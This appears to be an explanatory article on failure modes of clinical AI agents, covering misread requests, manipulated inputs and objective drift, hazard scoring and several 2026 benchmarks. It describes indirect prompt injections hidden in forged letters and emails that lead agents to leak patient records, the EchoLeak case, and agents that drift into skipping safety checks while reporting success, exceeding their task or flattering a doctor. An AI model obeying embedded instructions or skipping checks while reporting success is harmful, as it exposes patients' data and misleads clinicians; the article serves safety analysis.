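# How clinical AI agents fail: misread instructions, manipulated inputs and objective drift

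## How a clinical AI agent works and where it can go wrong

A clinical AI agent is a language model that carries out health-care tasks in several steps by using other software. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people converse with a language model. An agent also connects the model to other programs, so that its output can search a patient's record, draft a prescription, book a visit or send a message. Each request to another program is known as a tool call.

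Researchers define AI agents in slightly different ways. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has at least one of four features: it works in a loop where earlier outputs shape later steps, it calls outside tools or databases, it keeps a memory of the task, or it divides the work among cooperating modules. A general-purpose model that answers a single medical question does not qualify. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, which interprets language and images, from the agentic system around it, which organises those abilities around a goal. Tool use matters most for the failures described below, because an agent with tools can act on a mistake by changing a record.

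So far, health services use agents mainly for administration. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, mapped products for scheduling, billing, note-taking and insurers' approvals, and found no peer-reviewed evaluation of most of them. PolyAI (2026), which sells conversational agents, announced that its software reschedules appointments directly in Epic, a widely used electronic health record (EHR) system. An EHR holds a patient's notes, results, medications and orders. Oracle, which sells a competing EHR, has an agent that suggests billing codes and creates orders, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*. Clinicians can also use ChatGPT to ask questions about Epic records, as TechTarget reported in *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Prescribing is the newest and most contested use.

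### From a sentence to a changed record

Suppose a patient, Ruth Adler, sends her doctor's practice a message through its website: "renew my blood-pressure tablets and tell my new clinic". She still sees her doctor there but has also started going to a second clinic near her new job. The practice uses an agent to handle such messages.

The program that runs the agent first assembles a text for the model, containing the practice's standing instructions, Adler's message and a description of each available tool. The instructions are to renew only current medicines at the current dose, only if the last kidney blood test is less than a year old, and to pass everything else to a nurse. The model writes a plan to find the tablets, check that a renewal is safe, place the order, find the new clinic and inform it. Then it writes a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and a patient.

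The model cannot open the record itself. The surrounding program recognises the line, passes the request to the EHR and adds the result to the text. The model produces its next step from this longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message or the program reaches its step limit.

In Adler's case the first result lists two medicines. Lisinopril is current; her doctor stopped amlodipine last year because her ankles swelled. The model settles on lisinopril, and every later step takes that choice as given. Had it settled on amlodipine, the later steps would have built on the mistake just as smoothly. The full record of an agent's steps, tool calls and results on one task is its trajectory, and when all goes well Adler's looks like this:

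| Step | Kind of tool | System changed |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the medication list | Read | None |
| Look up the latest kidney test | Read | None |
| Open a letter from the new clinic in Adler's file | Read | None |
| Find the clinic's address in a directory | Read | None |
| Order more lisinopril | Write | The practice's EHR, then the pharmacy's queue |
| Send the clinic a note about the medicine | Write | The new clinic's inbox |
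| Reply to Adler | Write | The practice's patient website |

Nine words from the patient have led to changes in the systems of three organisations.

### Tools that read and tools that write

Most of these tool calls would use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the common standard by which health software stores and exchanges records. HL7, the body that maintains the standard, divides all the content that can be exchanged into "resources", such as a patient, a test result or a medication order. A program requests a resource much as a browser requests a web page. The National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial* describes a patient who uses a phone app to list her medicines. The app builds a web address that includes her patient number and sends it with the GET command, which reads data. Three other commands change the data on the server.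 POST usually creates a resource, PUT replaces one and DELETE removes one.

HL7's *SMART App Launch* sets out how apps get access to patient records. One permission lets an app read and search any resource for the current patient. A much wider one lets it read and write everything the current user can access. If a nurse starts an agent under the wider permission, it can alter any chart she could alter, however small the task she intended.

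The effect of a single write can depend on two fields. In HL7's FHIR specification, a prescription has a status, such as "draft" or "active", and an intent, such as "proposal" or "order". For Adler's lisinopril, those fields determine whether the write creates a suggestion that waits for a doctor or an order that a pharmacy may fill.

Reading a record doesn't change it, but it still carries risks. Everything the agent reads becomes part of the text the model uses to write its later messages, and most of it is protected health information (PHI), the US legal term for health information that can be tied to an identified person. The law firm Willkie summarises the definition as covering information in any form about a person's past, present or future health, care or payment for care, when a health-care organisation covered by the law, or a business working for one, holds or transmits it. Properly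 de-identified data are not PHI. The word "lisinopril" identifies nobody by itself, but it is PHI when it appears beside Adler's name in the practice's file, as is every other entry the agent opened to find it.

The range of tools available to agents is growing. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reported that Epic's own agents can now obtain information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. Epic also plans to admit outside agents in 2027, according to Deans (2026) in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*. These agents would connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method of linking AI applications to tools and data, but Epic's representative did not specify which clinical or administrative functions they would reach. Brendan Keeler, a consultant on health-data exchange, said that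 "MCP is just an API", meaning an interface through which programs send each other requests. An agent using that interface can do only what the functions behind it allow. Keeler added that software that operates an EHR's screens as a person would can sometimes reach more of a workflow, so narrow FHIR permissions do not necessarily confine such an agent.

### How the renewal can fail

An agent misreads an instruction when it takes a legitimate request to mean something the requester did not intend. Adler wants her new clinic to know which tablets she takes, but her request could also be read as coming from a patient who is leaving the practice for good. An agent that reads it this way starts the practice's transfer procedure, closing her registration, cancelling her next check-up and forwarding her file. This is a wrong workflow, a sequence of clinical or administrative actions that nobody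 should have started, or that the agent started for the wrong patient. Each tool call is valid and succeeds, so no software reports a fault.

Manipulated input is text, images or data that someone has altered to make the agent act wrongly, for example by putting a false dose in an imported medication list. In a prompt injection, the model treats the manipulated input as an instruction. This works because the practice's rules, the patient's message and the contents of every opened document all reach the model as text, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. The injection is indirect when it arrives in a document or a tool result.

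Suppose the letter from Adler's new clinic is forged. Below the letterhead, it contains an instruction in white text on a white page for any software that processes the letter to send the complete record to a certain address. A receptionist would not see the instruction, but the agent receives it with the rest of the text and may comply, giving a stranger Adler's whole history. This would be data misrouting, the delivery of patient data to a person, record or system not entitled to it.

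Objective drift happens when an agent gradually departs, over many steps or rounds of tuning, from the goal its operators gave it. The practice wants safe renewals, but every month its staff adjust the agent and keep the version that completes the most requests without a nurse's help. An outdated kidney test is the most common reason for involving a nurse, so after several rounds the version in use no longer looks for the test, although nobody has changed the written rule. Something similar can happen within one long task. After a series of failed look-ups, the agent may use its remaining steps to finish the renewal and ignore the condition attached to it.

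Adler's last test is two years old. The practice made the rule because lisinopril can affect the kidneys and raise blood potassium. The agent renews the tablets and replies, "I have renewed your tablets and told your new clinic." The reply is true, but the missing check is a silent error, one that produces no alert and does not show in the final answer. To find it, someone would have to read the trajectory and notice the missing step.

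A prompt injection can also make an agent start the wrong workflow, and an agent that confuses two clinics with similar names can send data to the wrong one even when there is no attacker.

### Objective drift and data drift

Hospitals already monitor their prediction software for data drift, in which the patients or the records change while the goal stays fixed. If Adler's laboratory gave the kidney test a new code, the agent would search under the old code, find nothing and pass every request to a nurse. Its goal would still be safe renewals, but it would be missing the test results it needs.

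Xu, Ko and Kvedar give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction program (not an agent) that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43 per cent within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, although the number of patients there fell by 35 per cent. The program was doing the same task on a different mix of patients.

Xu, Ko and Kvedar classify this as "model drift" and use "agentic drift" for unstable behaviour when an agent repeats a task, such as checking less consistently or taking more or fewer steps. Agentic drift in their sense is a symptom that either objective drift or a change in the records could produce, and counting steps cannot show which. The cause matters because monitoring incoming data would catch the laboratory's new code but miss the practice's retuned agent, whose inputs have not changed. The developers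 Walsh interviewed for *5 'heavy lifts' of deploying AI agents* have an agent that searches cancer patients' records for side effects of immunotherapy. They check both the data and the model for departures from what they expect, and they log every step to confirm that the agent uses only permitted tools and databases.

### Actions that finish before anyone reads them

A chatbot that received Adler's message could only have answered it. It might have named the wrong tablet, but she or a pharmacist would have had a chance to catch the mistake before anything happened. An agent may have sent the order to the pharmacy before anyone reads its reply. Xu, Ko and Kvedar give the example of dictation, where a transcription error in an older system spoils a note, but an agent may place medication orders based on the same error before a clinician intervenes. Staff can cancel an order that the pharmacy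 has not yet filled, but they cannot undo the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger.

The usual safeguard is a person who approves each write. Utah is testing this safeguard on requests much like Adler's, in a pilot with the company Doctronic. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The pilot began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

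Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how the system handles a request to renew a prescription. The patient proves her identity and names the medicine. The system then checks the earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and recommends a renewal or further checks. It cannot start a treatment or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the pilot's first phase. If the agent chose the wrong tablet during that phase, the practitioner could still refuse the recommendation.

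A newer Utah pilot moves physician review from before a prescription is sent to after. Since October 2026 an app from Nolla Health has prescribed eight acne creams and gels, under a review schedule described in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards, once a week. From then on, a physician checks at least 10 per cent of them once a month, so as many as nine in ten may reach patients without a clinician reading them.

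## Failure catalogues and hazard analysis

Using hazard analysis, an engineer who knows an agent's design can predict many of its failures without running it. The engineer asks what would happen if each part received or produced the wrong thing, and traces the effects through to the patient. For the agent at Adler's practice, the analysis would start from a list of the texts that reach the model, the tools the model can call and the people who check its work.

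Several groups have published catalogues of agent failures that could help with hazard analysis. They used different methods and divided failures into categories differently.

### What the catalogues separate and merge

The most detailed medical catalogue is *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It sorts the failures described in 113 papers, found by searching six databases, into seven categories. Four concern the agent's own work: faulty reasoning, hallucination (plausible but false output), misuse of tools, and loss or confusion of patient information held in memory. The other three are automation bias (clinicians' tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically), worse recommendations for disadvantaged groups, and "adversarial and distributional failures", which combines prompt injection with poor performance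 on patients unlike those in the training data. A hospital would probably assign prompt injection to its security staff and the poor performance to whoever validates the model.

OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes guidance on software security, compiled its Top 10 for Agentic Applications through more than a year of consultation. Over 100 researchers, practitioners and suppliers contributed, and a board with members from bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute reviewed the list. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), by one of the list's leaders, gives a mechanism and an example for each entry. Most entries assume an attacker, who might plant a new goal in a document, poison the agent's memory or forge a message from another agent. Two are broader. "Cascading failures" covers any fault, accidental or malicious, that spreads through linked agents. "Rogue agents" groups objective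 drift with sabotage, covering any agent that leaves its intended purpose because of repeated injections, compromised components or "behavioural drift".

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for leaders of academic medical centres, lists five failures, none of which involves an attacker. The list is based mainly on reasoning about how clinical products work. Three of the failures are errors that pass from one agent to the next, agents that exceed their task ("scope creep"), and actions based on an outdated copy of the record. The other two are "automation surprise", when a clinician discovers an action that nobody requested, and "sycophancy", when an agent confirms a doctor's tentative diagnosis because the doctor proposed it.

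*Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 articles and groups their concerns into seven ethical challenges. One challenge combines the spread of errors between agents with the difficulty of establishing who is responsible. These problems need different remedies, since a tamper-proof log helps investigators trace an error but does nothing to stop it. The classification in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for deciding where to place a check, because it sorts risks by the stage of work at which they arise, from taking in information through planning and acting to reviewing the outcome and learning from it.

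A hospital that relied on only one of these lists would overlook at least one of the three ways Adler's renewal could fail. The forged letter is an adversarial failure in the medical preprint and a "goal hijack" in the OWASP list, but it fits none of the handbook's five failures. The agent that closes Adler's registration comes closest to the handbook's scope creep, while OWASP has no entry for a legitimate request that an agent misunderstands. The dropped kidney check fits OWASP's "rogue agents", but none of the preprint's seven categories describes an agent whose goal has shifted.

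### Nine paths from cause to consequence

Pairing each of the three causes with each of the three consequences gives more even coverage. The paths below are constructed examples. Some extend cases in the handbook chapter or in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents might help laboratories that examine tissue.

| Cause | Wrong workflow | Data misrouting | Silent error |
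|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | A nurse asks an agent to sort incoming results. It infers that one needs follow-up and writes to the patient. | A doctor says "copy the family in", meaning the daughter in the room. The agent sends the biopsy result to every listed relative. | A pathologist asks for "prior biopsies". The agent searches only this hospital's files and omits an earlier melanoma from a tidy summary. |
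| Manipulated input | Hidden text in a referral letter tells software to class the case as an emergency. The agent books an urgent scan. | An emailed query contains a hidden request for earlier correspondence. The agent replies with other patients' letters. | Someone has deleted a penicillin allergy from an outside record. The agent imports the record and reports no allergies. |
| Objective drift | An agent that seeks insurers' approval adapts to past decisions. It begins requesting treatments that insurers approve quickly, whatever the doctor chose. | Staff tune a messaging agent to avoid follow-up questions. It starts attaching whole charts, and an insurer's clerk receives psychiatric notes. | Staff tune a drug-interaction checker to raise fewer alerts. It stops checking medicines bought without a prescription and still reports "no interactions found". |

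The columns overlap, since a misdirected chart can also go unnoticed for months. The last column covers paths where people see only a plausible answer. The causes can combine, as when hidden text exploits an already ambiguous request.

### Why the paths exist

Adler's forged letter could work because instructions and data share one stream of text. Office software has the same weakness. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since repaired flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. In a variant that Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the email thread, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker. The employee clicks on nothing suspicious, and Copilot uses the employee's own permissions. An agent that reads referral letters and can send email could be attacked in the same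 way.

Agents misread instructions because people leave out details that they expect a colleague to fill in. A nurse who asks for sorted results, for example, does not add that the agent should contact nobody. A hospital can supply some of the missing detail in a standing document that tells the agent which tools to use and when to involve a person. Ngo and colleagues point out that such documents can also be ambiguous or imprecise, and that staff must revise them whenever policies or systems change.

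Agents often have more permissions than their tasks require. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, many commercial tools request broad access to the EHR at installation because this simplifies integration. Ngo and colleagues consider the potential harm proportional to the scope of a tool's permissions. Agents can also pass permissions to other agents. Sotiropoulos describes a programming agent that gives a less trusted agent a powerful access credential along with a task. In a clinic, a scheduling agent might gain the right to prescribe in the same way.

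Narrow permissions would stop a message-sorting agent from editing the medication list, but they would not prevent harmful use of a permission the task requires. Adler's agent must be able to write to other clinics, so it can write to the wrong one. OWASP's entry on tool misuse includes such cases, where every tool call is within policy but the sequence still does damage.

Errors persist because later steps build on earlier results, usually with no indication of how reliable those results are. In an example from *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI*, an agent attributes a patient's raised inflammatory markers to recent surgery without properly considering sepsis. If it then searches for articles on inflammation after surgery, it will find accurate ones that appear to support the wrong conclusion. Errors also pass between agents, as when a diagnostic agent sends a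 mistaken recommendation to a scheduling agent, which then triggers a request to an insurer. A correct result can also become wrong during a task, for example if a doctor stops a medicine an hour after the agent read the medication list.

### How small error rates add up

An agent has more chances to make an error in a longer task. If it completes each step correctly with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. At 98 per cent per step, it completes 20 steps without an error about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰), so about one run in three contains at least one error. At the same rate, it would complete the seven steps of Adler's renewal without an error about 87 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent over 20 steps, it would need to get each step right about 99.7 per cent of the time.

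The medical preprint extends this calculation to failures with different probabilities:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ)

The formula gives a combined risk lower than the sum of the separate probabilities, not substantially greater, as the paper concludes. Twenty failures at 2 per cent each sum to 40 per cent, while the formula gives 33 per cent, because it counts a run with two failures only once. The combined risk is still far higher than the risk at any single step, so the concern about long tasks is justified.

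Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose an agent opens the wrong chart at the start of 2 per cent of its tasks and makes no other errors. Each step is then correct 98 per cent of the time, but so is the whole task, because all the errors fall in the same 2 per cent of tasks. The 67 per cent figure would greatly understate how many tasks succeed, and it would not show that the failed tasks are wrong from beginning to end.

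Shared causes also weaken safeguards. Two independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of errors would together miss 1 per cent. If both compare an order with the same outdated medication list, they may miss the same errors, in which case the second check adds nothing. The preprint proposes a "Defence in Depth Score" for layered checks, but the score multiplies each check's probability of success. This gives the probability that every check catches the error, although one would be enough. The two checks would score 0.81, and adding a third of the same quality would lower the score to 0.73.

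An agent may also become less reliable as a task goes on. The preprint cites studies in which models hallucinated more in multistep work than when answering single questions. In others, long interactions pushed earlier patient history out of the text the model could use. If a developer measured the 98 per cent on short tasks, the true figure for 20 steps could be well below 67 per cent.

Recovery, by contrast, raises the chance of success. An agent that enters an invalid patient number receives an error message and can try again. If it repaired half of its errors before they had any effect, the error rate per step would fall to 1 per cent, and 20 steps would succeed about 82 per cent of the time. But an agent can recover only if there is some sign of an error. A search that returns the record of a different Ruth Adler looks like a success. Even when an agent does detect an error, it cannot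 recall a letter it has already sent. The 67 per cent figure therefore illustrates how fast small errors accumulate, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

### Scoring the hazards

A hospital with a long list of hazards has to decide which to address first. Failure mode and effects analysis, a method that began in aerospace and spread to surgery and pharmacy, offers one way. A team goes through a process step by step, lists how each step could fail, and gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. These are severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and detectability (D), where a high detectability score means that the failure is hard to detect. The product is the risk priority number:

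RPN = S × O × D

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team starts with the highest numbers. Here are two cells of the hazard table with invented scores:

| Hazard | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a patient an unrequested message about a result | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |
| The agent imports a record from which someone has deleted a penicillin allergy | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |

The message is probably common and mostly a nuisance, and the patient may well ask the practice about it. The missing allergy is presumably rare, but it could kill a patient, and the agent's report would not reveal it.

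The main objection is that the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank hazards without measuring the distance between them. A hazard with a likelihood of 8 is more frequent than one with a 4, but not necessarily twice as frequent, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. In this example, multiplication gives a nuisance and a potentially fatal error almost the same priority. The result also depends heavily on a guess, because nobody knows how often people tamper with imported records. If the team rated the likelihood of the deleted allergy at 1, its number would fall to 81; at 3, it would rise to 243.

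The preprint adds a composite score, a weighted average of the risk priority numbers for its seven categories. An average can hide the most serious hazard. With equal weights, for example, six categories at 100 and one at 900 give a composite of 214. The preprint leaves the threshold for safe deployment to future research.

They also sort consequences into four levels, from a minor output error to a risk affecting many patients. The lowest level covers errors that someone catches before they influence a decision. A team that based its severity scores on these levels would count detection twice, once under severity and again under detectability.

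The method is safer if the team requires a safeguard for every hazard that could kill, whatever the product of its scores, and uses the numbers only to rank the rest. The scoring session is still useful because the team has to consider how anyone would notice each failure.

### The delay between an action and its discovery

A detectability score rates how likely someone is to notice a failure, but not how long that would take. According to the handbook chapter, the delay between an action and its discovery is "the relevant safety variable" and grows with the agent's autonomy.

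One reason is that a repeated fault harms more people the longer it lasts. Suppose the agent at Adler's practice renews 50 prescriptions every day, and skipping the kidney test endangers one patient in 50. If a careful nurse reviewed all the renewals daily, she would find the fault after one endangered patient. If she reviewed them weekly, she would find it after seven, and if monthly, after about 30.

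If Adler's practice checked only a random 10 per cent of renewals once a month, the minimum in the later phase of Utah's acne pilot, the first month's sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the 30 dangerous renewals. A single dangerous renewal would have a 90 per cent chance of never being reviewed. Sampling is therefore much more likely to detect a drifting agent than a single forged letter.

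Delay also makes an error harder to reverse, because other people and systems act on it. When an agent submits a mistaken request to an insurer, the error reaches the insurer's system before any clinician looks at it. A wrong dose sent to Adler's new clinic could enter that clinic's chart, and correcting the practice's own record would not remove it.

The handbook recommends automatic pauses to shorten the delay. For example, a message-handling agent might stop when an unusual share of its messages goes to an unexpected destination. This could catch a mass diversion of records, though probably not one misdirected chart. Requiring approval before every action removes the delay, provided the approver pays attention. The handbook warns that a clinician who has accepted 200 recommendations in a row will examine the next one less carefully, and that a near-zero rejection rate may mean the check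 has become a formality.

Their scheme's controls are weakest for reading the EHR. It requires a clinician to approve each order or change to the medication list, but for reading it requires only a summary-level log, with no approval or off switch. Yet each path in the table's middle row begins when the agent reads something. An investigator tracing a leaked chart would need to know which document the agent opened just before it sent the chart, and a summary might not include that.

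### Why catalogues cannot give frequencies

The likelihood score in such an analysis is usually the least certain, and the catalogues do little to make it more certain. Hallucination is a main or important secondary topic in 78 of the 113 papers covered by the medical preprint, but that number reflects researchers' interest in hallucination rather than how often it occurs. About 28 per cent of the papers concern radiology and medical imaging. Primary care, surgical assistance and health administration together account for 7 per cent, although health services today use agents mostly for administration.

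Repetition across catalogues is weak evidence as well. Eight of the 21 articles that Xie and colleagues included were reviews, so the same original finding may have been counted several times. The OWASP list reflects what its contributors judged most critical across all industries, so a hospital cannot infer how often a failure occurs on a ward from its position on the list. A failure that is missing from a list is not necessarily rare. Qi and colleagues describe their survey as illustrative and expect new risks to emerge as agents change.

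The underlying studies also have limits. Fan and colleagues identified 557 studies of medical agents and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulated settings, old datasets and small expert evaluations. Calculating a failure rate requires counts of both failures and attempted tasks. Researchers who run agents on simulated patient records can obtain both counts, and some have developed their own categories for the failures they observed.

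## Misread instructions and wrong workflows in simulated patient records

Researchers can test an agent on simulated patient records without putting patients at risk. They write a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with known correct outcomes, and record how often the agent reaches those outcomes. They can also repeat a task to see whether the agent fails the same way twice.

### How a simulated record works

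To turn Adler's renewal into a benchmark task, researchers would build a small copy of the practice's EHR, with her two medicines and the outdated kidney test in her chart. They would give the agent tools that read and change this copy, so any order it placed would appear the next time it read the medication list. Then they would give the agent her message and the practice's rules, let it work until it stopped, and check the result.

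One way to check is to inspect the final state of the records. A short program can confirm that the EHR holds no new lisinopril order and that a nurse has received the request. This check is objective, and an agent cannot pass it just by claiming to have done the task. However, an agent would also pass if it never looked for the kidney test and involved the nurse only because the ordering tool had crashed. Catching that requires checking the trajectory. Since several routes to the right outcome may be acceptable, researchers usually write a marking scheme and have another language model, the judge, apply it.

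The charts can be synthetic, with invented patients, or real, with identifying details removed. Three benchmarks from 2026 cover work that health services might want to automate.

### Paperwork, specialist questions and patients' requests

*χ-Bench* (also written CHI-Bench; Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 75 tasks in US health-care administration, split equally into three groups. In the first group, the agent works for a hospital or practice and asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In the second, it works for the insurer and reviews such requests. In the third, it contacts patients with serious long-term conditions, offers them a support programme and writes a care plan.

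The agent uses 87 tools to work in a simulator of 20 health-care applications with synthetic patients. It has a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, insurance rules and medical criteria. It cannot undo submitting a case or handing it to the next role. A run passes only if the final records satisfy a set of programmed checks and a judge model approves the work.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and agent software, running each task three times with each combination. Of the 6,750 runs, 864 passed, or about 13 per cent. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the company's Claude Code software, passed 28.0 per cent of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its Codex software passed 20.9 per cent. The agent software made a large difference. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed 15.6 per cent of runs in one program and 3.1 per cent in another.

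In another test, one agent requested approvals and a second agent reviewed the requests for the insurer. GPT-5.5 had passed 30.4 per cent of these 23 tasks when it acted only as the requesting agent. With an agent on each side, no run passed, and most stalled before the insurer's medical director reached a decision.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor sent a specialist a written question. The charts are real Stanford records with identifying details removed and dates, demographics and some clinical values changed. The agent reads the charts and places orders through FHIR, averaging 27 tool calls per task. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks, which contain 670 checkpoints in total, such as finding a test result, calculating a risk score, ordering the right dose and writing a sound note.

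GPT-5.5 completed 46.3 per cent of the tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.7 per cent. The other ten models completed between 5.3 and 29.3 per cent. Averaged across the models, half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, 19 per cent orders and other actions, 18 per cent written notes and 12 per cent finding data.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested agents that deal directly with patients. A language model plays a patient with an invented history, a request and one of six personalities, such as anxious, terse or sceptical. The agent sees the chart but must find out through conversation what the patient wants. It has 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, remote consultations and personal details.

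Ten models each handled the same 1,200 scenarios. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then read every conversation, including its tool calls, and scored it from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. An average of 3 or more was a pass.

| Dimension | Lowest pass rate (%) | Highest pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (judging how urgently the patient needs care, and from whom) | 32 | 88 |
| Clinical safety | 56 | 99 |
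| Workflow accuracy | 58 | 98 |
| Conversational quality | 69 | 100 |
| Clinical helpfulness | 89 | 100 |
| Task completion | 93 | 100 |

These rates look much better than those of the other two benchmarks, largely because the standard is lower. In χ-Bench, one failed check fails the run, whereas in PatientAgentBench a score of 3, meaning "adequate", is a pass. Only scores of 4 and above require the agent to have carried out the task with a tool, so an agent can pass on task completion without having done so. A dimension that a conversation hardly tests also gets a 4 by default.

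### Misreading, missing knowledge and failed tool calls

A failed run shows that something went wrong, but the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer wording might help an agent that misreads requests, but would do nothing for one that does not know a drug's side effects or cannot write a valid tool call. Chen and colleagues sorted all 5,886 failed runs in χ-Bench by cause:

| Category | Share of failed runs (%) | What happened |
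|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 35.4 | The agent had the relevant facts but made a wrong medical or procedural judgement |
| Workflow completion | 23.3 | It left out a required step |
| Abstained or stuck | 15.6 | It ran out of time, repeated itself, stopped early or refused to act |
| Policy compliance | 13.2 | It misread the wording of a rule |
| Tool use | 10.7 | It made a malformed or misdirected tool call |
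| Test software | 1.0 | The simulator or the program running the agent crashed |
| Hallucination | 0.8 | It asserted something that its input contradicted or did not support |

The policy category comes closest to misread instructions, since an insurer's rule is a standing instruction to the agent. Chen and colleagues distinguish misreading a rule from misapplying it. Suppose an insurer pays for a shoulder operation only after six weeks of physiotherapy. An agent that takes this to mean six sessions has misread the rule. An agent that understands the rule but counts a leaflet of home exercises as physiotherapy has misapplied it, and its run belongs in the clinical reasoning category instead.

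Agents may have misread some rules because they never opened the relevant policies. Across all runs, they opened on average 29 per cent of the handbook policies that the correct solution relied on. They opened 18.5 per cent in runs that ended in a misread rule, compared with 44 per cent in runs that ended in a clinical reasoning error. The comparison is rough because the three groups of tasks cite policies in different ways.

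Missing medical knowledge seems to explain fewer failures than the size of the reasoning category suggests. When Chen and colleagues removed the procedural part of the handbook, GPT-5.5's success on the insurer's tasks fell from 32.0 to 17.3 per cent. Removing the medical library hardly changed the success rate. Liu and colleagues found that outright wrong conclusions were rare among the reasoning failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. More often the agent had the right idea but omitted a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning.

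A failed tool call can end a task even when the agent understands it. In one χ-Bench run, Kimi K2.6 had to contact a 69-year-old woman with severe depression who was taking less of her antidepressant than prescribed because of the cost. The agent left the required prefix off the name of the first tool it called. The error message listed the correct names, but the agent never used one. It tried to reach the server by other means, including a program it wrote, and used up its budget without starting on the case.

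The mix of causes also varies between models. In *EHR-Complex*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents 3,915 questions about a database of 365,000 patients from one US hospital system. The agents answered by writing short programs or queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. The best model answered 62.3 per cent correctly. The most common cause of Kimi K2.5's failures was misunderstanding the question, which accounted for 38 per cent of them. For OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, it was faulty query logic, at 41 per cent, often after the model had identified the general intent. Clearer questions would probably help Kimi K2.5 more than GPT-4.1.

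### How agents misread particular requests

An agent can drop a condition set earlier in a conversation when the user words a follow-up question differently. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) introduces EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark in which a simulated user starts with a vague question about a hospital database and refines it in conversation. To illustrate the problem, the paper describes a user who asks for patients with diabetes. The agent keeps the diabetes condition if the user then asks "How many of those are over 65?", but may drop it and query all patients if the user asks "And what about their age, specifically over 65?"

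The exchange is only an illustration, but it shows the most common kind of inconsistent failure. The team examined tasks that an agent solved in some attempts and failed in others, and traced 75 per cent of those failures to faulty queries, typically ones that left out part of the earlier conversation. They had set the agents' randomness to zero, so they attribute the differences between attempts to the simulated user's wording. When a query drops a condition, no error message appears, and the user receives a plausible number that answers a different question.

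Agents also misread the word "first". Lee and colleagues found that they often looked up a patient's first hospital visit when the question concerned the first visit for a particular diagnosis. For example, a man might come to hospital with a broken wrist in 2019 and with heart failure in 2021 and 2022. A researcher studying how soon patients return after their first admission for heart failure needs the interval from 2021 to 2022, but an agent that starts from 2019 would measure the time from the broken wrist to the first heart failure admission.

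EHR-Complex contains many questions of this type. One template finds each patient's earliest admission with a given diagnosis and a given laboratory test, then counts the days to a later admission, but the wording does not always make this clear. One question refers to "an initial admission with diagnosis HLD and lab Baso", which could mean the earliest admission that meets both conditions, or the patient's very first admission if it happens to meet them. A wrong answer to such a question may be the question writer's fault. Qiao and colleagues checked for faulty questions among the 954 test questions that four recent commercial model set-ups all failed. Expert reviewers examined 500 of these and judged 95 per cent valid.

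A small misreading does more damage when a question covers many patients, because it changes which patients are counted. Kimi K2.5 averaged 85 per cent on questions about one patient and 40 per cent on questions about groups.

Sometimes the correct answer is that the patient's record contains no matching data. In *FHIR-AgentBench*, Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions that required searching de-identified hospital records in FHIR format. The best agent answered half of the questions correctly. For about 24 per cent of the questions, the correct answer was empty. An agent that always returns a result could answer a request for a patient's kidney test from the past year with one from two years ago.

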